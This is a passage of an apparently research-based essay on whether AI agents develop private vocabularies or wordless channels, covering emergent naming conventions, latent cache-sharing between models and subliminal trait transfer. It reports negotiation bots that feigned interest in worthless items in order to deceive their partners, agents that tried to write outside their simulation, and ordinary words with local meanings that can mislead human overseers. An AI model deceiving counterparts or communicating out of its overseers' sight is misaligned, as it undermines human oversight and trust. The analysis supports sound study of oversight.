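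Adams and Čapek can't both be right about what a common language does in general. Adams's Babel fish causes wars by letting everyone understand each other. Čapek's Domin expects robots that understand each other to unite, so he plans to give them different languages. If understanding made them fight, he should have let them keep a common one.

### Two plans for agreement

From his youth, the German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz worked at intervals on a universal symbolic language. Every simple idea would have its own sign, and every complex idea would combine the signs of its parts. Other seventeenth-century scholars also designed universal languages, but Leibniz wanted one in which people could calculate.

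In papers from 1679, Leibniz tried representing concepts as numbers. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human," traditionally defined as a rational animal, is 2 × 3 = 6. The statement "every human is an animal" is true because 6 is divisible by 2. If "monkey" is 2 × 5 = 10, every monkey is also an animal, but "every monkey is human" is false because 10 is not divisible by 6. Leibniz imagined two philosophers in a dispute picking up their pens and saying "Let us calculate."

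Leibniz never finished his universal language. His method needs a complete list of simple ideas, and nobody has produced one that others accept. René Descartes had seen this difficulty in 1629, when he wrote of an earlier proposal that such a language would first require the true philosophy. Leibniz answered that the language and the philosophy could improve together. They have done so in narrow fields such as mathematics, where formal logic now lets computers check proofs line by line and settles some arguments as he had hoped.

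But calculation can settle a dispute only when somebody has made a mistake. Two haulage firms can agree on every figure in a joint delivery and still each want the larger share of the saving. Hammond and colleagues distinguish this kind of conflict from miscoordination. Leibniz had a remedy for miscoordination, but he expected it to resolve conflict too.

Ludwik Zamenhof, an eye doctor, grew up in Białystok, then in the Russian Empire, among Poles, Russians, Germans and Jews who spoke different languages and often hated each other. He came to think that their different languages were a main cause of the hatred. In 1887 he published Esperanto, which has a regular grammar that takes weeks to learn. He meant it as everyone's second language, so that no people would have to give up its own or adopt a neighbour's.

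The first world Esperanto congress, at Boulogne in 1905, drew nearly 700 people. It declared that the language was tied to no political or religious cause, which helped it spread but meant that speakers did not have to share Zamenhof's hope of peace. Two years later, a group of reformers left to promote a revised version called Ido, splitting the movement between two languages. More than 3,700 people registered for the tenth congress, due to open in Paris on 2 August 1914, but the organizers cancelled it when the First World War began that week.

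This is weak evidence against Zamenhof, since hardly any of the soldiers spoke Esperanto. Later governments considered the language dangerous. Nazi Germany banned Esperanto organizations, and Stalin's police arrested and shot Esperantists during the Great Terror, partly for writing to foreigners. These governments feared contact between their own citizens and people abroad more than the language itself.

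Languages that millions of people do share offer a better test, and they have not reliably prevented violence. Both armies in the American Civil War spoke English. Nearly all Somalis speak Somali, and their state collapsed in civil war in 1991. Nearly all Rwandans speak Kinyarwanda, and this made the killers easier to organize during the 1994 genocide, when a radio station used the language to urge listeners to kill Tutsi and to tell them whom to look for. In Yugoslavia, Serbs, Croats and Bosniaks could easily understand each other before they went to war, and their states promoted separate standard languages afterwards, so the division of language was partly a result of the conflict.

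Such a list proves little by itself, because anyone can pick wars to suit the argument. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin studied civil wars between 1945 and 1999 more systematically. They reported in 2003 that ethnically diverse countries, by measures that include language, were no more likely to have a civil war than other countries at the same level of income. A common language plainly doesn't prevent large conflicts, but it may still prevent many smaller quarrels, which never become wars and so never enter the data.

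### Separating enslaved people by language

Slave traders held Domin's theory long before Čapek wrote it down. William Smith, who surveyed the coast of West Africa for an English trading company, wrote in *A New Voyage to Guinea* (1744) that peoples on either side of the Gambia river couldn't understand each other. He considered this lucky for Europeans who came to buy slaves. He wrote that captives would attempt anything to be free, and he knew of whole crews they had surprised and killed. He therefore advised captains to buy from several nations. He thought that with "some of every Sort on board", a plot was no more likely to succeed than the Tower of Babel was to be finished.

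This is the argument from Genesis turned into practical advice, and it was meant to stop kidnapped people from freeing themselves. A writer who uses it as a precedent for AI also adopts the slaver's idea of safety. Historians disagree about whether the method worked.

Scholars disagree first about how often traders mixed their captives. They once thought the Atlantic crossing scattered captives at random and left each of them among strangers. Many now think that ships tended to carry groups from the same stretch of coast, who shared languages and customs and sometimes included relatives. A captain who followed Smith's advice by sailing from port to port to mix his captives spent longer on a coast where crews died quickly. Practice on land varied, and some slaveholders in Louisiana tolerated and even encouraged African language communities. Traders' labels for different "nations" were also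 unreliable, so it is hard to know how mixed any ship or plantation was.

Several revolts suggest that a common background helped the rebels. Most of the rebels in New York in 1712 were probably Coromantee, from what is now Ghana. The Stono Rebellion of 1739 in South Carolina grew to about eighty people, and its leaders probably came from the Kingdom of Kongo. At Pointe Coupée in Louisiana in 1791, the plotters were nearly all Mina, a community with its own language. They made their plans at a gathering on an estate where one of them regularly held dances for Mina men.

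These cases fit Smith's view, but they can't isolate the effect of language. People from one region might also share a religion, military experience and reasons to trust each other. Any revolts that mixing prevented left no record. A common language was also not enough for a revolt to succeed. Colonial forces crushed the first two revolts, and the Mina plot was exposed after bad weather delayed it and one of the plotters approached a man who had doubts.

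The revolution in Haiti, which began in 1791, did succeed. *Debating the Haitian Revolution and Kongomania*, an exchange in the journal The Americas, is about who led it. David Geggus challenges the view that it was essentially an African revolt under Kongo leadership, and wants historians to pay more attention to Creoles, who had grown up in the colony. John Thornton and James Sweet are among those who responded. By current estimates, a little under half of the people brought to the colony by ship in the decade before the revolt were from West-Central Africa, the region that includes Kongo.

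Both accounts pose a problem for the theory of separation. If people from Kongo led the revolution, the trade had brought together large numbers of people who spoke related languages. If Creoles led it, they shared Haitian Creole, which had developed on the plantations among people who arrived without a common language. Masters could buy people who spoke different languages, but they couldn't keep them without a common one indefinitely while also requiring them to cooperate. Enslaved people needed years or generations to build a new common language, and AI agents that can already translate would need far less time.

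### What this material can establish

Fiction can't show how likely an outcome is, because the writer chooses the ending. Čapek could have had the National Robots save humanity or destroy it. Stories about disaster are also more likely to be produced than, say, a film in which two defence computers exchange sums and nothing goes wrong. But stories do record what people feared. The university essay on *Colossus* notes that the film opened a few months after the first connection on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and links it to anxiety about joining computers together.

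Vivid stories can also distort judgement. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people in a year, and another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although the first question also covered floods caused by Californian earthquakes. Someone who has seen *Colossus* may likewise find it easier to believe that two computers will invent a language and retaliate when people cut the line than that some unspecified failure will occur between two computers, even though the detailed version must be less likely.

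The historical cases are stronger evidence than the stories because they happened, but they are few, and they involve humans, who take years to learn a language and rarely have only one goal. Researchers can't use these cases to estimate how likely similar outcomes are for software, but the cases can suggest what to test, because each claim depends on a specific condition that researchers could look for in AI agents.

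| Claim | Where it comes from | What would have to be true of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Division prevents revolt | Domin's plan in Čapek; the slave traders' advice | They can't translate, or learn each other's language, faster than people can divide them |
| Cutting a link provokes retaliation | *Colossus* | They want the link, notice the cut and control something dangerous |
| Common speech spreads infection | Stephenson | Reading a message can change what an agent does next, and agents pass it on unchecked |
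| Understanding does not bring peace | Adams; civil wars within one language | Their aims conflict, so that clearer messages leave the dispute in place |

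## Do AI agents invent words and languages of their own?

People who say that AI agents have invented a language may mean different things. The agents may have developed shorthand for messages they could have written in full. For example, the shop's agent might shorten its water order to "SW500 x20 15/3". They may have given a word a local meaning that an outsider would not guess. If the shop's agent and its suppliers' agents called any late truck "a Tuesday", their messages would contain only English words, but a person reading them would expect the water on the wrong day. Or the agents may have built a new language, with its own vocabulary and its own rules for combining words into messages that nobody has sent before.

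An outsider can often expand shorthand by reading earlier, longer messages. A new language is harder to read, but it looks foreign from the start. An ordinary word with a local meaning is the easiest to miss, because the message looks normal.

### Two stories about secret languages

The most famous case of machines inventing a language comes from Facebook. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls. Two bots saw the same items, but each had its own private point values for them, and they had to agree in English on who got what. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then practised against another bot, adjusting towards whatever earned more points. When both bots adjusted, their messages drifted away from human language. Points depended only on the deal, so the bots were not rewarded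 for good English.

The researchers solved this by letting only one bot learn, while its partner kept imitating people and did not change. A message that the partner couldn't follow was unlikely to lead to a deal. They also trained the learning bot on human dialogue again after every four practice updates.

Facebook's researchers responded to the drift by changing a training method, because they wanted bots that could bargain with people. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) presented the drift as a new language, and within weeks other outlets wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told Fast Company that such bots might, for example, repeat a word five times to ask for five copies of an item, and compared this to the shorthand that human communities create. The bots'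 behaviour in ordinary English was arguably more troubling, even though people could read every word. Without being designed to, some bots feigned interest in items that were worthless to them in order to concede those items later.

GibberLink, a demonstration from a London hackathon in February 2025, caused a similar stir. In a video of it, two voice assistants discuss a hotel booking by phone, discover that both are AI, and switch from English to electronic chirps. The programmers, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, had told the assistants to switch when they recognized another AI, but many people who shared the video took the chirps for a private language. The chirps came from ggwave, an existing program that encodes text as sound, much as a dial-up modem did with data. The text was still English, and anyone with ggwave could decode it.

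### How a group settles on a word

Neither story shows agents agreeing on words without human help. Researchers have studied how agents might do this with a simple model called the Naming Game, which *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) traces to a 1995 paper by Luc Steels. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, 2006) reduced the game to rules that need almost no intelligence. A population of simple programs has to find a name for an object, and none of them has one at the start.

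1. Chance picks two agents, a speaker and a hearer.
2. The speaker offers one of the words it holds for the object. If it holds none, it invents one.
3. If the hearer knows the word, both agents keep it and drop all their other words for the object.
4. If the hearer doesn't know the word, it adds the word to its list.

Here is one way the game could go for four agents.

| Game | Speaker → hearer | Word | Does the hearer know it? | Agent 1 holds | Agent 2 holds | Agent 3 holds | Agent 4 holds |
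|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 2 | bolu (new) | No | bolu | bolu | nothing | nothing |
| 2 | 3 → 4 | tig (new) | No | bolu | bolu | tig | tig |
| 3 | 2 → 3 | bolu | No | bolu | bolu | tig, bolu | tig |
| 4 | 4 → 1 | tig | No | bolu, tig | bolu | tig, bolu | tig |
| 5 | 1 → 3 | bolu | Yes | bolu | bolu | bolu | tig |
| 6 | 3 → 4 | bolu | No | bolu | bolu | bolu | tig, bolu |
| 7 | 2 → 4 | bolu | Yes | bolu | bolu | bolu | bolu |

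After seven games all four agents say "bolu", though none of them planned this or could see the whole group. In game 5, agent 1 held both words and happened to pick "bolu". If it had picked "tig", which agent 3 also knew, three of the four would have held only "tig".

The group always agrees in the end. Whatever words the agents currently know, there is some chance that one agent will speak twice to each of the others and use the same word every time. The first game ensures that the hearer knows the word, and the second makes the hearer drop all others. With *N* agents this takes 2(*N* − 1) games, or six games for four agents. If the chance of such a run is *p*, the chance that the group still disagrees after *k* stretches of that length is at most (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows.

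The researchers ran simulations to find out how long agreement takes, which that proof doesn't show. With 1,000 agents, about 500 different words were in use at the peak. The number of games needed to reach agreement grew roughly as *N*<sup>3/2</sup>, so a population ten times larger needs about 32 times as many games, or about three times as many per agent. At first, the share of games that succeed after *t* games is about 3*t*/*N*², which for 1,000 agents means about 3% after 10,000 games. Then success rises sharply and one word takes over. The rise is steeper in larger populations. If real agents behaved like this, someone who sampled their messages early on would find little common vocabulary and get little warning of the change.

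The model simplifies communication by assuming that any agent can meet any other, that the hearer always finds out which object the speaker meant, and that no agent prefers one word to another. It also has no grammar, so it can explain how a group comes to share a convention such as a name, but not a whole language.

### The same game with people and language models

In 2015, Damon Centola and Baronchelli tested the idea on people, as Baronchelli (2026) describes in a blog post. Players met in pairs, looked at the same face and earned a reward if they gave it the same name. They could see their partner's answer but not what the rest of the group was doing. In groups where any two players could meet, one name spread until everyone used it. When players could meet only some of the others, different names could survive in different parts of the group.

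Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran a similar game in 2025 with groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents. Each pair picked names from a fixed list, gaining points for a match and losing them for a mismatch. The agents remembered only a few of their own recent rounds, and nobody told them that they belonged to a group. The groups still settled on shared names. *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, from City St George's, reports that the results held for four models, all now old: three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

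The game rewarded agreement, so a sceptic could attribute the agents' coordination to the people who set it up. But the reward doesn't explain which name the agents agreed on, which was the more surprising result. If the members of a group have no favourite name, one would expect different groups to settle on different names about equally often. Some groups instead kept settling on the same one.

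A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the names are A and B, and an agent picks each half the time on its first turn. After a mismatch, an agent that said A switches to B 60% of the time, while an agent that said B switches to A 40% of the time. A test of agents' first choices would find no bias, because the uneven response appears only after a failed round. In a group, repeated mismatches push agents towards B, and B usually wins.

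In the study's last experiment, small groups of agents also overturned conventions that had already formed. They kept using a different name until the whole population adopted it. The minimum size of such a group matters to anyone who wants to introduce a word or prevent others from doing so.

The number of agents matters too. In a later PNAS paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Baronchelli and colleagues varied the size of the group. According to Baronchelli, this could strengthen a bias, create one, or reverse the preference that agents had individually. Size can matter partly because of chance. Among the four agents in the table, a single lucky pick could settle the outcome. Among several hundred, lucky picks largely cancel out, so a slight lean in how agents respond to failure can decide the result almost every time. A developer who tests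 ten agents and sees no consistent preference therefore can't assume that a thousand will have none.

### Words that nobody asked for

In all these experiments the agents' task was to agree on a name, so the results don't show whether agents coin words while doing something else. Some evidence comes from a test in which a wiki asked each agent for a username, with no guidance on what to choose. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examines the 1,201 resulting names, such as "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The names contained 4,128 capitalized pieces, but only 256 different ones. "Open" appeared in 432 names and "Scout" in 138.

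In a simple model that accounts for most of this, each newcomer builds a name from three pieces, usually copying each piece from one of the last thirty names. Only about 6% of the pieces were new to the wiki. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* applies the same model to how human first names go in and out of fashion. Agents can therefore develop a common naming style by imitation alone, even if they get no reward for matching and the names aren't very useful.

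The Emergence World platform gives agents more to talk about. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* describes the platform as of May 2026, with ten agents living in a simulated town that has more than 40 locations, New York's actual weather and access to live news. Each agent has a memory of events, a diary, a record of its relationships and more than 120 tools. The agents can change the town's rules if 70% of them approve. A town can run for weeks without losing its history, so agents can still be using a phrase from the first day much later.

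In September, the company published a study of the language that had developed in eight such populations. In one world, agents called independent reviewers "cold hands". In another, "the ledger remembers" came to mean that an agent's past actions would count against it. No one had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for doing so. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) reports that agents used "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times. If they all lived in one town of ten agents that ran for 16 days, each used it about 30 times a day on average. At that rate, they were probably repeating it out of habit as much as to communicate.

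Baronchelli, who did not run the study, notes that it showed neither an entirely new language nor deliberate hiding, although headlines suggested both. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) and Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) both reported that up to half of all messages were indecipherable in some worlds. That figure is a maximum, and it doesn't show that the agents were trying to keep anyone out. Some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon that referred to nothing clear. The jargon may have meant little to the agents either. A message that puzzles people is good evidence of a code only if other agents can act on it correctly.

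The study also ran each world only once, so it shows that such phrases can arise, but not how often they would arise again or which features of a town encourage them.

A platform called GlossoGen allows researchers to repeat such experiments under controlled conditions. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes it as a project led by Elias Stengel-Eskin of the University of Texas at Austin and Simon Kirby of the University of Edinburgh. In one scenario, a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that communicates by sounds and colours, falls dangerously ill on Earth. A stranger who can see the symptoms but knows no Veyru medicine must work with a remote doctor who knows the medicine but can't see the patient. The alien gets worse while they talk, so unnecessary words delay its treatment. If the emergency recurs, the two have good reason to replace a long description with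 a short label.

GlossoGen also includes a game of spot the differences, in which agents developed a language of their own under pressure, according to Schmidt Sciences. "Language" is used broadly here, since the project focuses mainly on time-saving conventions that a pair of agents might develop. A label for a set of symptoms is shorthand if both agents could still write out the description, but it has become a word in its own right if a new agent joins and uses it correctly without ever having seen the description. The platform is meant to help answer several questions, including how newcomers learn such codes.

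The researchers are also concerned about people who might need to replace an agent partway through a task, and they include a human's ability to do this in "interoperability". A person who took over from the doctor after many rescues would inherit a conversation full of unexplained labels.

### Which coined words catch on

In *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, Baronchelli and colleagues (2026) found that agents coined many names but shared few of them in every setting studied. They followed newly coined names through 2,557,395 messages from 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 simpler grid worlds and Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents.

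Agents were more likely to adopt a name the more they had seen it, and adoption was highest close to the agent who had coined it. In the towns and on Moltbook, shorter names spread better. The names that spread through a town within hours were mostly for tools and proposals, so other agents had a practical reason to learn them. In one town, the agents coined a burst of names after they tried to write outside their simulation.

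A tool's name can matter beyond conversation because learning it lets an agent do something new. In the simulated towns, an agent could build a tool and propose it to the others, and once the town had voted to register it, any agent could call it by name. Baronchelli (2026), in *Neuralese in plain English*, reports that agents built 50 such tools and that 29 of them were each used by at least eight of a town's ten agents.

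These records are observational, so they can't fully separate the effect of seeing a word from other reasons for using it. Two agents near each other may adopt the same name because they are working on the same problem. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Attraction, Not Adaptation* how misleading a shared vocabulary can be. They compared 42 topical forums on Moltbook over 18 weeks, using a measure of how far two sets of word frequencies differ, where zero means identical. The average difference between forums rose from 0.39 to 0.52.

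Li and colleagues followed long-standing members of each forum and found that their writing did not become significantly more alike. Newcomers tended to write like their chosen forum from their first post, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer. The forums' vocabularies could therefore diverge without any agent changing how it wrote. The forum agents did not appear to have any long-term memory, whereas agents in Emergence World kept several kinds of record, which may explain why phrases became established there.

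### Plain English with a local meaning

Shared terms are harder to notice when they don't look like names, as with "clean null" in one of the simulated towns. Agents used the phrase for a claim that someone had tested properly and found to have no effect, a meaning a scientist might guess. An agent then built a grading tool that returned CLEAN_NULL as one of its results. From then on, as Baronchelli points out, a reader had to know what the tool counted as a proper test to understand the result, and that information was in the tool.

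To test for local meanings more directly, Baronchelli and colleagues devised a guessing game for groups of ten players, using six objects with no distinguishing features. Agents running on Qwen models called the objects "red", "green" and so on, although they had no information about colour. A person reading the messages would reasonably have concluded that the objects were coloured.

The researchers then ran the game with 20 new groups and looked at the last 20 rounds. Two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time, compared with 16% for agents from different groups. Objects in one group had no set counterparts in another, so the researchers matched them in whatever way made agreement between groups highest, which makes 16% a high estimate.

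This is stronger evidence of local meaning than a strange transcript, because agents in different groups used ordinary words differently and their choices could be compared. Such a vocabulary can also be incomplete, since even within a group, two agents failed to use the same word 37% of the time. If one agent tells another to move the "red" object, a human reader may misunderstand the message, and so may the second agent.

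Baronchelli's title mentions neuralese, which usually means messages made of numbers that people can't read. When agents instead use English words with meanings specific to their group, a human overseer can read every word and still misunderstand the message.

### Has anyone shown a new language?

Agents that start without any human language have built simple languages of their own. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) describes agents that learned from scratch to act and send signals in a grid world, where they had to cooperate to collect valuable targets or carry out actions in the right order. Their signals developed several properties of human language. A signal's form bore no necessary relation to its meaning, and agents could refer to things that were not in front of them. They could also combine parts into larger messages. This property, called compositionality, lets a speaker describe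 new situations with familiar parts instead of needing a new signal for each.

The environment such agents operate in affects which words they invent. OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* describes earlier experiments in which agents invented words for landmarks based on position, such as "top-most". These words worked because all the agents used the same map coordinates. When the researchers made each agent see the world from its own position, "top-most" no longer referred to the same landmark for every agent, and the agents identified landmarks by colour instead.

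AI agents can invent a vocabulary that people can interpret. *AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese news report, covers work by researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and the University of Namur. They gave agents no words or code and let them invent and revise words according to whether communication succeeded. The method worked on 37 datasets, including the chemistry of wine, NASA's records of planets around other stars, and images of birds. Each word remained tied to a typical pattern in the underlying data, so a person could look up what the agents meant by it. Machines with sensors that have no human equivalent could use such words for things English has no words for.

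Agents that run on language models start out knowing English and many other languages, which are good enough for most tasks, so they have little need to build another. There is evidence so far that they shorten human language and give its words local meanings, but not that a group of them has replaced it, unprompted, with a full language of their own.

AI agents can invent compact notations when people ask for them. *When LLMs Develop Languages* presents a method in which language models write notations for their own reasoning that people need not be able to read. The method keeps the notations that lead to correct answers with fewer tokens. Because people chose the goal of brevity and dropped the requirement of readability, the result is stronger evidence that models can make a private notation than that they would do so without being asked.

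New agents also change a language when they learn it. The University of Gothenburg's *AI learns languages in a similar way to humans* describes an experiment in which pairs of agents developed words for colours in a game, then were replaced by new agents that learned from their dialogue and played the same game. It reports that the agents' colour words ended up close to human ones. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave language models artificial languages that were initially unstructured. The models added enough structure for two agents to communicate, and passing a language to a new generation made it easier to learn. But some vocabularies degenerated, with too few distinct words for the things they had to describe. Such a vocabulary is easy to learn because it leaves out distinctions that a speaker might need.

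## Can AI agents communicate without words?

A language model computes with numbers and turns them into words only at the end. Two models can therefore skip the words and pass the numbers to each other. Researchers have done this in experiments, and in December 2026 Microsoft's president warned that AI agents were beginning to do it.

### From words to numbers and back

Suppose the shop's agent is ordering bottled water and has written "Please send 20" so far. Its language model produces the next word in four steps.

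1. The model splits the text into tokens and looks each one up in a table, which supplies a vector, or list of numbers, for that token. In Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each list has 2,560 numbers.
2. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts every vector in light of the tokens before it, so the vector for "20" comes to reflect that this is a quantity in an order and not somebody's age.
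3. The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every token it knows.
4. The software picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the text, and the process starts again.

To avoid repeating earlier computation, the software also stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token at every layer. The key helps determine how much later tokens draw on that token, and the value is what they take from it. Engineers call this store the KV cache, which amounts to a record of how the model has interpreted everything it has read and written so far.

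Step 4 discards information. Suppose the model gives "cases" a probability of 55%, "pallets" 40% and "bottles" 5%. If the software picks "cases", the supplier's agent receives only that word, with no sign that "pallets" was also likely. The vector behind the word contained the information about the alternatives. The agent could express its doubt in another sentence, but it would have to generate that sentence one token at a time. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) also argue that text in general is slow to produce and often ambiguous, and that the receiving model has to rebuild from it what the sender had already worked out.

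A vector could hold more information than a token. Qwen3-4B chooses each token from 151,936 options and normally uses 16 bits to store each number in a vector.

| What the agent sends | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One token | log₂ 151,936 | 17.2 |
| One vector, counting every stored bit | 2,560 × 16 | 40,960 |
| One vector, if the receiver can tell apart only three values of each number | 2,560 × log₂ 3 | 4,058 |

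The second figure is about 2,380 times the first, but it is far too high, because rounding a model's numbers usually changes its behavior very little. The third is about 236 times the first. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) theoretically derive the same ratio for this model, and a ratio of 471 for Qwen3-14B, whose vectors are twice as long.

These are capacities, and a vector can carry much less information than its capacity allows. A vector that a model computes from an order can only contain facts that were in the order or the model. The receiver mainly benefits by not having to interpret the order again.

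### Handing over the memory

Some methods stay fairly close to text. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) mentions one called CIPHER, in which a model sends an average of its word vectors, weighted by probability. For the water order, the model would send a blend of 55% "cases", 40% "pallets" and 5% "bottles". Another method, StateDelta, sends ordinary text together with the changes in the model's hidden states, which are the vectors between its layers.

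Zou and colleagues went further with LatentMAS, a system in which no agent uses words until the last one answers.

1. The first agent reads the question and its own instructions as ordinary text.
2. Instead of picking a token, the software takes the agent's final vector and feeds it back in as the next input. It repeats this for up to 80 rounds.
3. The software copies the agent's whole KV cache and puts the copy in front of the second agent's own cache.
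4. The second agent carries on as if it had done the first agent's reading and thinking itself.
5. The remaining agents do the same, and the last one writes its answer in words.

Step 2 needs a correction because a model's final vectors follow a different pattern from its input vectors. The software therefore multiplies each final vector by a fixed matrix, *W*<sub>a</sub> ≈ *W*<sub>out</sub><sup>+</sup>*W*<sub>in</sub>, where *W*<sub>in</sub> is the table that turns tokens into vectors, *W*<sub>out</sub> turns final vectors into scores for tokens, and the plus sign marks an approximate inverse. This converts the final vector into a usable input without choosing a token. The correction raised accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3% on three tests and required no extra training of the models.

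*SkillMem* (2026), which builds on this system, explains that the saving comes from letting the next agent continue from the earlier context without decoding a message and encoding it again. The memory also accumulates. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a four-agent chain in which each agent passes on everything it inherited plus whatever it added, so the fourth agent receives the first agent's work in full rather than as a summary.

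In Qwen3-8B, the cache normally needs about 147 kilobytes for each token, while the token itself is about four bytes of text. A thousand tokens of context therefore need about 147 megabytes. Sending that much data is manageable between machines in one data centre but awkward between two companies over the internet, which partly explains why researchers have spent much of 2026 looking for ways to send less. Another obstacle is commercial, because customers who rent a model from its developer normally get its text but not its cache.

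### How well the wordless agents did

Zou and colleagues presented their results at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in July 2026. They tested the agents on nine standard benchmarks. Five covered mathematics, science and medicine, from school word problems to competition problems and graduate-level questions. Two covered everyday science and common sense, and two covered programming. The agents ran on five small models, three from the Qwen3 family and two from Meta's Llama 3 family. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver worked in sequence. In the other, specialists in mathematics, science and code reported to a summarizer.

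Each result comes from agents built on a single model, so the sender and receiver apparently had the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The method more or less requires this, because one agent's cache goes straight into another agent's layers.

Compared with the same groups using text, the wordless groups were about four times as fast and produced 70.8% fewer tokens in the chain and 83.7% fewer with specialists. They were also more accurate, by an average of 2.8% in the chain and 4.6% with specialists. News reports cited a gain of up to 14.6%, which is correct but compares the wordless chain with one model working alone. The results for Qwen3-8B on school word problems are fairly typical.

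| Arrangement | Accuracy | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 81.1% | 1,280 | 449 |
| Four agents using text | 92.3% | 2,324 | 1,739 |
| Four agents without words | 93.8% | 860 | 543 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from using four agents. Leaving out the words mainly made them more efficient to run. Averaged over all the published Qwen results for the chain, the wordless agents scored 7.7 percentage points above a single agent and only 1.5 points above agents that wrote to each other. In a few cases, they did slightly worse than the agents that wrote. On one competition test with 30 problems, the score rose from 53.3% to 56.7%, a difference of one problem.

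The speed gain is more convincing. On the competition problems, the wordless agents needed fewer than 50 rounds of silent calculation, while the text agents typically wrote more than 20,000 tokens. But every task had a single correct answer, and all the agents were working to find it. Agents working for a shop and a supplier with different interests might gain much less from reading each other's caches, and the two businesses would have good reason not to share them.

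### When the models differ

A model can't directly use a different model's cache, because the vectors may have different lengths and the same position in a vector may represent different things. To test whether a small network could learn to convert caches, Fu and colleagues trained one to map the cache of Qwen3-4B onto that of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The two models' caches were far apart before conversion. Afterwards, the converted cache fell within the region that the smaller model's own caches occupy, although it covered only part of that region.

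Their full method, Cache-to-Cache, first aligns the two models. It matches tokens by their spelling, because models split text into tokens differently, and matches layers from the last one backwards. A component called a fuser then merges the sender's cache into the receiver's, and a switch at each layer can block the sender's cache where it would hurt performance. Training uses 500,000 examples and changes only the fuser, not the two models.

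The cache exchange worked between models of different sizes and from different families, including Qwen, Llama and Google's Gemma. Receivers scored roughly 3% to 5% higher than with a text message and answered 2.5 times as fast on average. In one pairing of very small models, the cache exchange took 445 milliseconds, compared with 1,596 for the text exchange, 1,312 of which the sender spent writing out its analysis.

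However, each fuser serves only one sender and one receiver, so connecting ten models in every direction would take 90 fusers, and connecting a hundred would take 9,900. Private formats have long had this problem, which common protocols are meant to solve.

Weaver's shared basement would remove it here too, and something like that basement seems to exist for one kind of vector. Text encoders are models that turn a whole passage into a single vector, mostly for search engines. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduces vec2vec, which translates between the vectors of different encoders through a common space, with an adapter for each encoder. It learns to do this without any examples of the same passage encoded by both. This works because encoders trained separately seem to place passages in similar patterns. Similarly, someone with two maps of a country, one upside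 down and each in a different unknown script, could match the towns by the distances between them.

In tests translating from one encoder to two others, the translated vector was closest to the correct passage 99% and 95% of the time. Without translation, the correct passage ranked around 4,100th on average, about what guessing would give. But an encoder's vector represents a finished passage, while a cache is the working memory of a model in the middle of a task, so success with vectors doesn't guarantee success with caches. If the method did carry over, agents from different companies could exchange their states without an engineer first preparing that pair. An overseer could also use it to translate an unfamiliar model's vectors into those of a model that people understand better.

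### Traits hidden in ordinary data

Models can also pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. They instructed one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers. The sequences never mentioned cats, yet when asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes replied "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model.

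Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally failed to pass between models that had started from different weights. Algebra suggests why. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then shifts the teacher's by a small amount *d*. On any prompt, their outputs now differ by about *Jd*, where *J* measures how the output responds to each weight. A small training step that narrows this gap shifts the student's weights by *ηJ*<sup>T</sup>*Jd*, where *η* is the size of the step. The dot product of the two shifts is *η*|*Jd*|², which can't be negative. Copying the teacher on any prompt therefore tends to move the student's weights in the same direction as the teacher's, so the student can pick up a liking for cats by copying numbers. The argument fails when the starting weights differ, and it applies less well to a teacher that is following an instruction than to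 one that training has changed.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of retraining that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its retraining service works, so the paper concentrates on open models. Whichever explanation is right, the student has to train on the teacher's output. Reading a message doesn't change an agent's weights, so a supplier's agent couldn't pass a preference to the shop's agent this way during an order. The risk arises later, if a developer collects the agents' messages and trains the next model on them.

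### What "neuralese" means

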